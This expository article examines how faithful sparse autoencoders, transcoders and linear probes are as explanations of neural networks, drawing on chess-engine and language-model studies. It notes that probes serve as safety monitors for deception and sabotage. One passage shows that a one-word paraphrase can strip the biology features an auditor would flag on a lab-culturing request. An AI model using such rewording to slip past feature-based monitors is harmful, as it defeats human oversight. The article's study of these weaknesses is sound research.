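# Limits of explanations from sparse autoencoders and probes

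## What is being explained, and what lossless would mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which training tunes until the outputs are useful. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get from an input to an output. Interpretability research tries to recover that method, mostly by examining the numbers the network computes along the way, and to put it in a form people can use. Two common tools are the probe, a small classifier that checks those internal numbers for one chosen property, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks them up into simpler parts. Probes are already used outside research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how they went from a diagnostic technique to a safety monitor for language models.

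Both tools have to simplify, because an explanation that kept everything would be as hard to read as the network. The important questions are which parts they leave out and whether anyone would notice.

### Policies and activations

A policy is the function a trained network computes from its inputs to its outputs. A chess program's policy takes a position and returns a move. A language model's policy takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

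The network does this in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its trained values, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list at one layer for a particular input is called an activation, and it is a vector x with d entries. In GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each token's activation has d = 768 entries.

Researchers can read all 768 numbers, but the numbers come without meanings attached. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point, which no biologist can do with a brain. Even so, researchers typically do not know how the network performs its task.

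People think in concepts, which are properties they can name, such as "this statement is false". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the field by when researchers bring in the concept. They can pick a concept first and search the activations for it, as with a probe, or split the activations into pieces first and then ask what each piece means, as with an SAE.

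### What a probe computes

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

To build a probe for false statements, a researcher collects true and false sentences, runs them through the network, and saves the activations at one layer. The researcher then adjusts w and b, leaving the network unchanged, until false sentences score above zero and true ones below. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage and deception, gives the usual training objective, in which the loss for each example is log(1 + e^(−y·score)), where y is the correct label, +1 or −1. The loss is close to zero for a confident score with the right sign and large for a confident score with the wrong sign.

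Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed around the network, which take measurements without disturbing it. Their example is a photograph of the savannah that may contain a lion. The photograph contains a lot of information, but the answer to "lion or no lion?" is at most one bit, and the probe tests only for that bit.

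They also found that the error of their probes in ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block of layers, even though no layer can add information about the picture that earlier layers lacked. The layers rearranged information already in the pixels until a weighted sum could pick it out. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how well a weighted sum can pick out a concept, not whether the information is present.

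### Superposition, and why SAEs were tried

Reading the entries of the activation (the neurons) one at a time fails for most language models, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting those directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network that had only two numbers in which to represent five properties. When the properties were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was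 absent from 90% of inputs, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Overlapping directions cause interference. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property at full strength also produces a value of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. This does little harm as long as two properties seldom occur together. Superposition works much better in higher dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of what they found in the toy network carries over to real ones.

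If real activations are built this way, each one is a sum of a few directions from a large hidden set, and a suitable method might recover the set. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried this with an SAE, which works in two steps. The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few entries that are not:

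z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Each column of W_dec is a learned direction in activation space, called a feature, and together the features form the SAE's dictionary. Much of the literature also uses "feature" for the properties the network itself represents, which implicitly assumes that the SAE's features match those properties. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an SAE rebuilds the activation on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" from features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports.

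Training pulls in two directions. In the version Cunningham and colleagues used, the SAE minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation and the right-hand term is the sum of the active entries, scaled by a constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and fixed the count instead: the encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. They trained an SAE of this design with 16 million features on GPT-4.

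This training uses no human concepts, so a finished feature is just a numbered direction, and its label is added later. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the basic method, which is to show a language model some texts on which the feature is strongly active and some on which it is not, and ask what the active ones share. Cunningham and colleagues scored labels by having a model predict the feature's activity from the label alone and correlating the prediction with the real activity. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, while "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The negative score means the predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction, which a reader couldn't tell from the label's wording.

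A label based on the texts that activate a feature doesn't establish how the feature affects the output. To test this, researchers use ablation, which means removing the feature from the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that was active mostly on apostrophes. This weakened the model's prediction of "s" more than that of any other token, as we would expect if the model uses the feature to finish words like "let's".

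### What lossless would mean

An explanation is lossless if someone could recover the original activation exactly from the explanation alone. A lossless explanation also preserves the model's behaviour, because the later layers compute a fixed function of the activations they receive (for a language model, those at every token position). But an explanation can preserve behaviour without being lossless, because it can leave out any part of the activation that has no effect on the output.

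The network's own activations are lossless in a related sense. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard language models two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at one layer. The activations given to a probe or an SAE therefore still contain all the information in the prompt, so if an explanation leaves some of it out, the loss comes from the tool.

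It is also easy to be lossless without explaining anything, since printing out all 768 numbers would be lossless. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature could rebuild every activation perfectly by keeping a separate feature for each, but would reveal no structure. An explanation has to be shorter than the thing explained, or at least easier to take in. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) measures the trade-off between length and accuracy by treating an SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend. At seven bits per number, sending a GPT-2 activation directly takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits per token. A published SAE for GPT-2 has about 65 active features out of 25,000. Naming each active feature takes about 14.6 bits and giving its strength takes another seven, for a total of roughly 1,405 bits. This is much shorter, but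 the SAE accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations, and the rest is lost.

### Three kinds of loss in three numbers

Suppose a driving policy has an activation of only three numbers and brakes whenever the third is above 0.5. On some input the activation is (3, 4, 1), so the car brakes. An SAE used to explain this activation has one feature along each axis and keeps only the k = 2 largest feature values. Its encoder computes 3, 4 and 1 and drops the 1, so its decoder returns (3, 4, 0).

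The loss of numbers is the reconstruction error, the difference between the activation and its rebuilt version. Here it is (0, 0, 1), with a squared length of 1. The original has a squared length of 9 + 16 + 1 = 26, so the error is 1/26 of the total, or about 4%. (The penalty version does a different kind of damage. With the same three features and λ = 2, the cheapest rebuilt activation is (2, 3, 0), because the penalty shrinks the survivors too.)

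Over a whole dataset the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) spells out the scale: 0 is a perfect copy, 1 is no better than answering with the average every time, and values above 1 are possible. The denominator matters a great deal. Suppose the first two numbers are always 3 and 4, while the third is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the others. The variance is then 0.25, the mean squared error of the SAE is 0.5, and the FVU is 2, a terrible score. Let the first two numbers vary widely instead, with a combined variance of 100, and let the SAE go on copying them exactly. The FVU drops to about 0.005, which looks superb, although the SAE omits the same third number as before. Real models can behave like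 this: Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance overall and missed 33% of it outside one dominant direction.

Putting the rebuilt activation back into the network and running the later layers on it reveals the loss of behaviour. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) calls the resulting network an SAE-based proxy for the model. In the example, the third number is now 0, so the proxy does not brake, and an error of 4% has left the action wholly unexplained. If the policy had depended only on the first two numbers, the same error would not have changed the action. Gao and colleagues make this substitution in language models and measure how much worse the predictions get, because the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct may be what matters most for behaviour.

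Meaning is lost when features are labeled in words. Suppose the first feature is labeled "pedestrian ahead" but is active for any upright shape, including signposts. The label would be wrong even if the SAE rebuilt every activation perfectly and the proxy drove exactly like the original. Neither FVU nor the substitution test can detect this error, because neither calculation uses the label.

A probe discards more than this SAE does, because it turns three numbers into one. With w = (0, 0, 1) and b = −0.5, it gives both (3, 4, 1) and (300, −7, 1) a score of 0.5. It ignores the first two numbers, yet it predicts braking without a mistake. With w = (1, 1, 0) and b = −5, the score for (3, 4, 1) is 2, and it would be 2 whatever the third number was, so it doesn't reflect braking at all. How much a tool discards is therefore a poor guide to its value. A probe's value depends largely on whether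 the researcher chose the right concept beforehand.

### Plausible and faithful

These pieces form a chain in which the policy produces activations, a probe scores them or an SAE splits them into features, a person or a language model writes a label, and a reader draws a conclusion. The data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio apply to layers, also applies here. No later step can restore information about the activation that an earlier step dropped, unless it goes back to the network. But a later step can add a wrong explanation. A reader who sees "pedestrian ahead" active just before the car brakes will probably think the pedestrian is the reason, though the policy brakes because of a number the SAE left out.

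A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one matches the computation the model actually performs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and so make better decisions, while learning nothing true about how the model works.

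Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Prediction is the better test. Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to treat every description of a network's parts as a hypothesis and test its predictions about new inputs and ablations, partly because plausible descriptions are so easy to find. People have found them even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

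Jacovi and Goldberg treat an interpretation as an approximation that will differ from the model on some inputs, so they would rather ask how faithful it is, for which task and on which inputs, than expect it to be perfect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same intermediate steps. For the steps to match, the activations the explanation implies at each layer must stay close to the real ones over some stated range of inputs. Suppose that in all the driving data the third number is 1 exactly when the first is above 2. The rule "brake when the first number is above 2" then reproduces every recorded decision, but it describes a computation that the policy does not perform. The rule and the policy will give different decisions on the first input where that coincidence fails.

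## Explaining a policy through a copy of it

The rule "brake when the first number is above 2" describes an imitation of the driving policy, not the policy itself. Many published explanations have the same weakness. Two gaps usually separate an explanation from what its reader wants to understand.

A policy never exactly matches its training target, whether developers trained it to imitate people or to pursue an objective such as winning at chess. An accurate explanation of a policy that imitates chess players may therefore not describe how the players choose their moves.

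The other gap is between the policy and a copy of it. Because neural networks are hard to read, researchers often train a simpler model to reproduce the policy's outputs, a method called distillation, and read that model instead. Sometimes the copy is a replacement network, which can stand in for just one part of the original, such as a single layer.

### From chess players to Maia-3 to a transcoder

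Maia-3 is a chess model that predicts the move a human player with a given rating will make, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) trained it on fast games from the website Lichess. On 884,049 positions from real games, its top choice matched the human's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the best earlier model.

Even a perfect model of human play would score well below 100%. If 60% of players at a certain rating take a pawn in some position and the other 40% castle, a model that predicts a single move can be right at most 60% of the time. Monroe and colleagues suspect that such inconsistency explains why accuracy levels off at around 50% for weaker players. The 42.9% of moves that Maia-3 misses are therefore a mixture, in unknown proportions, of moves that nobody could have predicted and moves that a better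 model would have got right. Some of the apparent randomness is predictable from earlier positions. Adding the seven previous positions to the input of a small version of the model raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%.

A correct prediction doesn't show that the network predicted the move for the same reason the player made it. A player may take a pawn because she has overlooked a threat, while the network may have learned only that players with her rating usually take pawns.

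To see how the network arrives at its predictions, Monroe and colleagues used a transcoder. Maia-3 is a transformer, like most language models, and each of its layers has two parts. Attention moves information between squares of the board (or between words, in a language model), and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each square separately. A transcoder has the same build as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and tries to produce the MLP's output:

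TC(x) ≈ MLP(x)

Each feature therefore has a condition (the inputs that activate it) and an effect (the direction it adds to the output). This makes it possible to describe what the layer does step by step, although the MLP may reach the same output by different steps.

Monroe and colleagues trained their transcoder on two of the eight layers in an earlier checkpoint of Maia-3. They chose these two because they had limited computing power and because early tests suggested that these layers were among the easiest to interpret, so the other six may be harder to interpret. The transcoder had a mean squared error of 1.6%, which corresponds to an FVU of roughly 0.016 because they had rescaled the outputs to have a variance of one. They tried to label the first 20 features in each layer. One of these features responds to an enemy knight pinned by the active player's bishop. They could not interpret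 a few of the others, including two of the 20 in the earlier layer.

The 57.1% accuracy compares the finished Maia-3 with people, while the 1.6% error compares the transcoder with two layers of an older Maia-3. The two figures can't sensibly be combined, because the accuracy counts moves and the error averages squared differences between lists of numbers. Neither figure measures how often the network would still choose the same move if the transcoder replaced those layers.

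Suppose a chess teacher reads about the pinned-knight feature and concludes that players at a certain level notice pinned knights. That follows only if the transcoder matches the layers, the older checkpoint matches the finished network, and the network finds its moves the way people do. The 1.6% is evidence that the transcoder matches the layers, but the 57.1% is only weak evidence that the network finds its moves the way people do.

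### Replacement layers for Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, learned by playing against itself rather than from people. Its network learns to predict the moves that a look-ahead search selects with the network's help. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the engine's networks, BT4, with the search turned off. BT4 solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles this way, but only 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

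BT4 also has odd lapses. In one position White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. A faithful explanation of that preference would explain a mistake, so it wouldn't teach anybody how to win.

Lin and colleagues built replacements for all 15 layers, using transcoders for the MLPs and a comparable sparse module, Lorsa, for attention. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on each square. Every replacement explained more than 60% of the variance in the output it was copying, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) may be as high as 0.4 for some of them, compared with about 0.016 for the Maia-3 transcoder.

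This doesn't make the Maia-3 explanation better. Monroe and colleagues copied only two MLPs and no attention, and their transcoder probably used far more features at a time. They report a sparsity of 0.90 without defining it. If it means that 90% of the features are inactive, then about 800 of the 8,192 are active at once. A copy with 800 active features should be more accurate than one with 30, but also much harder to interpret.

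### Distilled decision trees

A copy can also stand in for the whole policy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distil a policy into a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in an action. They record what the agent does in many states and fit a tree to the records. They then let the tree take turns acting and add the states it reaches to the training data, so that it also learns what the agent would do after the tree's mistakes.

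To explain an action, the method traces the current state through the tree's questions to an action, and a language model describes this path in plain English. The method can explain an action only when the tree and the policy choose the same one, because otherwise the path leads to an action the agent didn't take.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, using hand-written policies so they knew the real reason for every move. Under the Rescue policy, an engineer clears rubble as soon as they find it. Under the Search policy, the engineer explores every room first. In some states, both policies lead to the same move. GPT-4 identified the strategy behind 90% of these moves under the Search policy when it had the tree's path. When it had only samples of the agent's states and actions, it identified none, because it assumed the agent was following the Rescue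 policy.

Another policy had the agent walk a fixed route and ignore everything else. Using the samples, GPT-4 correctly predicted 65% of the agent's next moves but never gave the right reason.

So a tree can use other states, where Search and Rescue lead to different moves, to recover reasons that a single action doesn't reveal. If two reasons lead to the same action almost everywhere in the data, there is very little evidence for telling them apart.

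Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever a person is on the crossing ahead. In 9,990 of 10,000 recorded states, somebody is on the crossing exactly when the robot's signal is red. In the other ten, somebody steps out while the signal is green. The tree learns the rule "stop when the signal is red", which gives the right action in 99.9% of the states. Whenever the robot stops at a red signal, the tree's explanation is that the signal was red, which is wrong because the robot stopped for the person. In the other ten states, the robot stops but the tree's rule is to drive on. The method gives no explanation when the actions differ, so the reader never sees the only states that would show the rule is false.

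Testing on random states may not help, because a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none of the ten. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) used trees that matched a policy on over 99% of sampled states, and did not count them as approximations. That was reasonable for comparing explanation styles on simple artificial policies. But the robot's tree would pass the same test, even though all of its errors fall in the states where a person is in danger.

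Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, proposes measuring the disagreement separately on the inputs that matter:

Δ = average of d(T(x), S(x)) over inputs x drawn from D

Here T is the original model, S is the copy, d measures how far their outputs differ, and D is a set of inputs that stresses one capability. For the robot, d is 1 when the actions differ and 0 when they match, so Δ is 0.001 over all the recorded states and 1 over the states where somebody steps out in front of a green signal. Wang cites a study of distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that did not show up in accuracy scores. But somebody has to think of the right D beforehand.

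Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, and argue that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier account of the same approach, describes the path only as rules that the agent *may* have used. This standard is sensible for predicting a robot's next move in familiar surroundings, but it gives much less assurance about what the robot will do in an unfamiliar situation, such as when a child runs into the road.

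### When the wording changes

Replacement networks for language models have a similar problem, since researchers usually measure their error on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how changes in wording affect the features of nine SAEs and transcoders from five model families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a Qwen model distilled from the reasoning model R1. The models are all small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

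The dataset contains 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with a target word that has many dictionary senses, and paraphrases of them at three levels. A minor paraphrase replaces one word before the target with a synonym. A medium paraphrase replaces all the content words before the target, and a major paraphrase is a language model's rewrite of the sentence.

Ladner and Althoff recorded the target word's activation under every paraphrase, took the smallest box containing all of these activations, and searched it for the point at which the features differed most from those on the original sentence. If two versions of a sentence gave the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (1, 0) and (0, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence. The results are therefore bad cases near the paraphrases, and the paraphrases themselves may change the features less.

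The measure is the overlap between the 20 strongest features at the original activation and the 20 strongest at the worst point found. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, so two lists with ten features in common have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average over all layers.

| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
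|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

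GPT-2's SAE did worst, with an overlap in its worst layer of 0.27 for minor paraphrases and 0.05 for major ones, where the two lists share only about two features. The paper's headline losses of 73% and 95% come from these lowest values across its layers, and most of the other networks did considerably better. However, a search finds only one bad point, and the box may contain worse ones.

The paper opens with a request to "culture" a sample using laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2's SAE concern biology, and a safety auditor who saw them might refuse the request. Ladner and Althoff then allowed "somebody" in place of "someone", and found an activation in the resulting box at which none of the four biology features was in the top eight. But they searched for exactly this outcome, so the example doesn't establish that a user who typed "somebody" would produce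 that activation.

Features can change between paraphrases even when the copy is good. If the model itself processes a paraphrase differently, a faithful copy should too, and Ladner and Althoff point out that the model changes its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases. A high overlap can also come from a useless copy, since one whose features never changed would score a perfect 1. The overlap measures how stable an explanation is, so they needed a separate measure of whether the copy matches the model.

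For this they use δ, the largest difference in any single entry between the copy's output and the correct one, at any point in the box. The correct output is the activation itself for an SAE, and the MLP's output for a transcoder. Nobody can check every point, but they can find a lower and an upper limit for δ. If a search finds a point where the difference is 0.05, then δ is at least 0.05. For the upper limit, a verification program calculates what the copy and the original could produce from the whole box, rounding outwards so that it misses nothing. If the difference never exceeds 0.2 in that calculation, it cannot exceed 0.2 anywhere in the box. The upper limit is certified, meaning that it is mathematically guaranteed to hold at every point rather than inferred from a sample.

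For the SAE at layer 1 of the Llama model, the median lower and upper limits were 0.055 and 0.225 under minor paraphrases, and 0.187 and 1.935 under major ones. For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, the certified limit was below 1. Ladner and Althoff saw differences of about that size in the model's own activations under the same attacks, so the copying error could be as large as the effect of the rewording. Later layers were worse in all the models. In GPT-2, the lower limit rose along with the upper one, so the copies themselves get worse, and looser calculations don't fully explain the increase.

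Retraining GPT-2's SAE at layer 6 with the size of the verifier's set of possible errors added to the training loss lowered the certified limit by about 90%. The average number of active features fell from 74.4 to 13.9, and accuracy on the original sentences fell slightly.

These gains are large, but the starting point was very poor. After retraining, the median certified limit was still about 50, even though the boxes typically extended only about 0.7 in each direction. For a quarter of the test sentences, the limit was above 870. Only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. In a separate test with boxes that extended only 0.01 in each direction, retraining worsened the median limit from about 11 to about 30.

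All of these guarantees also apply to only one layer at a time. Combining them into a guarantee for the whole model would require each layer's box to contain everything the earlier layers could produce, but at layer 6 the boxes are about five times too small.

### Testing a copy on the original model

Researchers can answer some of these objections by using the copy only to form a hypothesis, which they then test on the original. For the delivery robot, they could turn the signal green while somebody is still on the crossing. The tree's rule predicts that the robot will go, but the robot stays still.

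*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a test of this kind on a language model. Researchers at Anthropic asked their company's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to later layers as well as their own, to draw an attribution graph. This diagram shows which features contributed to other features and to the answer. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active as an intermediate step toward the answer, "Austin".

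So far, this finding was only about the transcoder. The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature in the original model and replaced it with a California feature, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the transcoder had misrepresented this step, the predicted change would probably not have appeared.

Lin and colleagues ran similar tests on Leela, again in the original network. They traced the low probability BT4 assigned to the checkmating move partly to a feature that detects the player's own pawns, which was active on the square g2. Removing the feature from that square raised the move's probability from 28.8% to 90.6%, almost the same as taking the real pawn off the board (91.7%). This is good evidence that the label correctly describes what the feature does in the original network. It is also about the easiest case one could pick, since the feature is in the network's first layer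 and detects something plainly visible on the board.

Other results were harder to interpret. The checkmate depends on a white bishop that guards h7, and three features appeared to carry that information. Blocking their contribution lowered the probability of the move only from 28.75% to 23.35%. When Lin and colleagues subtracted the contribution twice, the probability fell to 0.7%. They conclude that similar features in several layers jointly carry the information. That may be right, but subtracting a contribution twice reverses its sign, which puts the network in a state that ordinary positions may never produce.

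Šekrst and Geld treat intervention as the best available standard, while noting that the features still belong to the transcoder. The Sacramento result shows that changing the activation along one direction changes the answer as expected. It doesn't show that the model uses this direction as a single unit, or that the other steps in the graph all have counterparts in the model.

Interventions on features also cannot test what the copy left out. Some of the Leela replacements fail to capture up to 40% of the variance, so a consideration that influenced the move might have no feature for researchers to remove. Each test covers only one change to one input, and attribution graphs take a lot of human effort for every prompt, so researchers can check only a small part of what a model does. They are least likely to think of testing the rare inputs on which the copy and the model differ.

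## What a probe can read and what the model uses

A linear probe avoids the problem of copies because it works on the original network's activations, but its accuracy is hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the delivery robot's activations to predict whether somebody is on the crossing, and the probe is right 99.9% of the time. The robot may use that information to decide when to stop, or it may carry the information but stop for some other reason. The probe may also be responding only to the colour of the signal. Such a probe would score just as well, because a person on the crossing and a red signal almost always occur together in the recorded states.

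### What the score measures

Researchers test a trained probe on labelled inputs held out from its training. They often do this at every layer and report the best one. A common metric is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen example of the concept higher than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Testing on new examples shows whether a probe has memorised its training set, but not whether it responds to a signal that only happens to coincide with the label, because the new examples contain the same coincidence. The researcher also doesn't change the activations to see what happens to the output, so even a perfect AUROC can't show that later layers use the information.

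*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a probe that predicts from one layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request. High accuracy supports the claim that refusal is decodable from those activations, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might represent something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.

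### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the task itself. If the activations preserve the whole input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn to predict anything the input determines, whether or not the model computes it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this, using probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

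They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags from text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them during its own training. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The bigger probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may therefore come from its own capacity to learn. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered the score on the random tags to 80.6% but barely lowered the score on the real ones.

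Later work found problems with this check. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible probe is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. That accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and selectivity doesn't cleanly separate their effects. Selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes on the same activations, but it can't detect a probe that relies on a correlate of the property.

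A similar problem arises in property inference, where researchers studying word meanings train a model to predict properties that people list for a word, such as "has fur", from a language model's vector for that word. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, repeated this with the properties shuffled among the words. On one dataset, the method scored 0.25 with the real properties and 0.10 with the shuffled ones. Its ceiling, measured by predicting the properties from themselves, was 0.27. On another dataset, the real and shuffled scores were 0.74 and 0.30. The paper attributes the shuffled scores to the structure of the datasets, in which most words have very few of the listed properties.

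They describe the shuffled scores as nearly equal to the real ones, but by their own figures the shuffled scores are only about 40% as high, and properties made of pure noise scored about 0.01. So most of the real score depends on matching words with the right properties. In a more worrying test, they replaced each word's category (that a dog is an animal, for instance) with a random one and left its other properties alone. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, so one can learn very little from the overall score about whether the vectors contain correct categories.

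### Probes that respond to a correlate

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple argument for why accuracy cannot reveal a correlate. Let T be 1 for a surgeon and 0 for a nurse, and let N be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.4N

The second score is 1.4 for male surgeons, 1 for female surgeons, 0.4 for male nurses and 0 for female nurses. It is 0.4 higher for men than for women in the same profession, but every surgeon still ranks above every nurse, so both scores have an AUROC of 1.

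Klein tested this on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. He trained probes on biographies in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, which is close to the real proportions in the dataset. A language model then rewrote other biographies, changing only the first name, pronouns and gendered nouns. For probes with an AUROC of about 0.998, changing the gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, depending on the probe. Replacing neutral words with synonyms moved it very little.

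Most of this came from the training sample. The systematic shift largely disappeared when equal shares of surgeons and nurses in the sample were men. In another test, Klein built a sample of product reviews in which first-person wording was correlated with negative opinions, though the two are unrelated in ordinary reviews. The probes picked up the wording. Balancing the sample is a good remedy, but the researcher has to know which correlate to balance.

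Sometimes a concept and its correlate coincide completely in a probe's data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell whether Qwen3-14B was working on a deductive, inductive or abductive problem, and it was right 100% of the time. But each type of problem came from its own dataset, so any difference in vocabulary or layout between the datasets would have been enough to tell the types apart.

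Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything that the name of the dataset could predict from the activations, and accuracy dropped to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format. The experiment can't show this, because each type of reasoning had its own dataset, so removing the information about the dataset also removed the information about the type of reasoning. Distinguishing a probe for reasoning from a probe for format would take deductive and inductive problems in the same format.

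In arithmetic, the correlate can be another step of the same calculation. The last digit of 23 × 17 = 391 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit can succeed by decoding the 21. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for geometric patterns, such as helices, that quantities like these form in the activations of three language models. They then removed the directions for related quantities. This weakened the pattern in 81% of 1,330 tests, which suggests that at least part of it came from the related quantities. For the last digit of a product, the pattern weakened in all 30 tests.

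### Information that the model does not use

A probe may find the right concept in a model's activations even if that concept makes no difference to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting the information. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, then deleted the directions the classifier relied on and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, and then had BERT predict words from the remaining activations.

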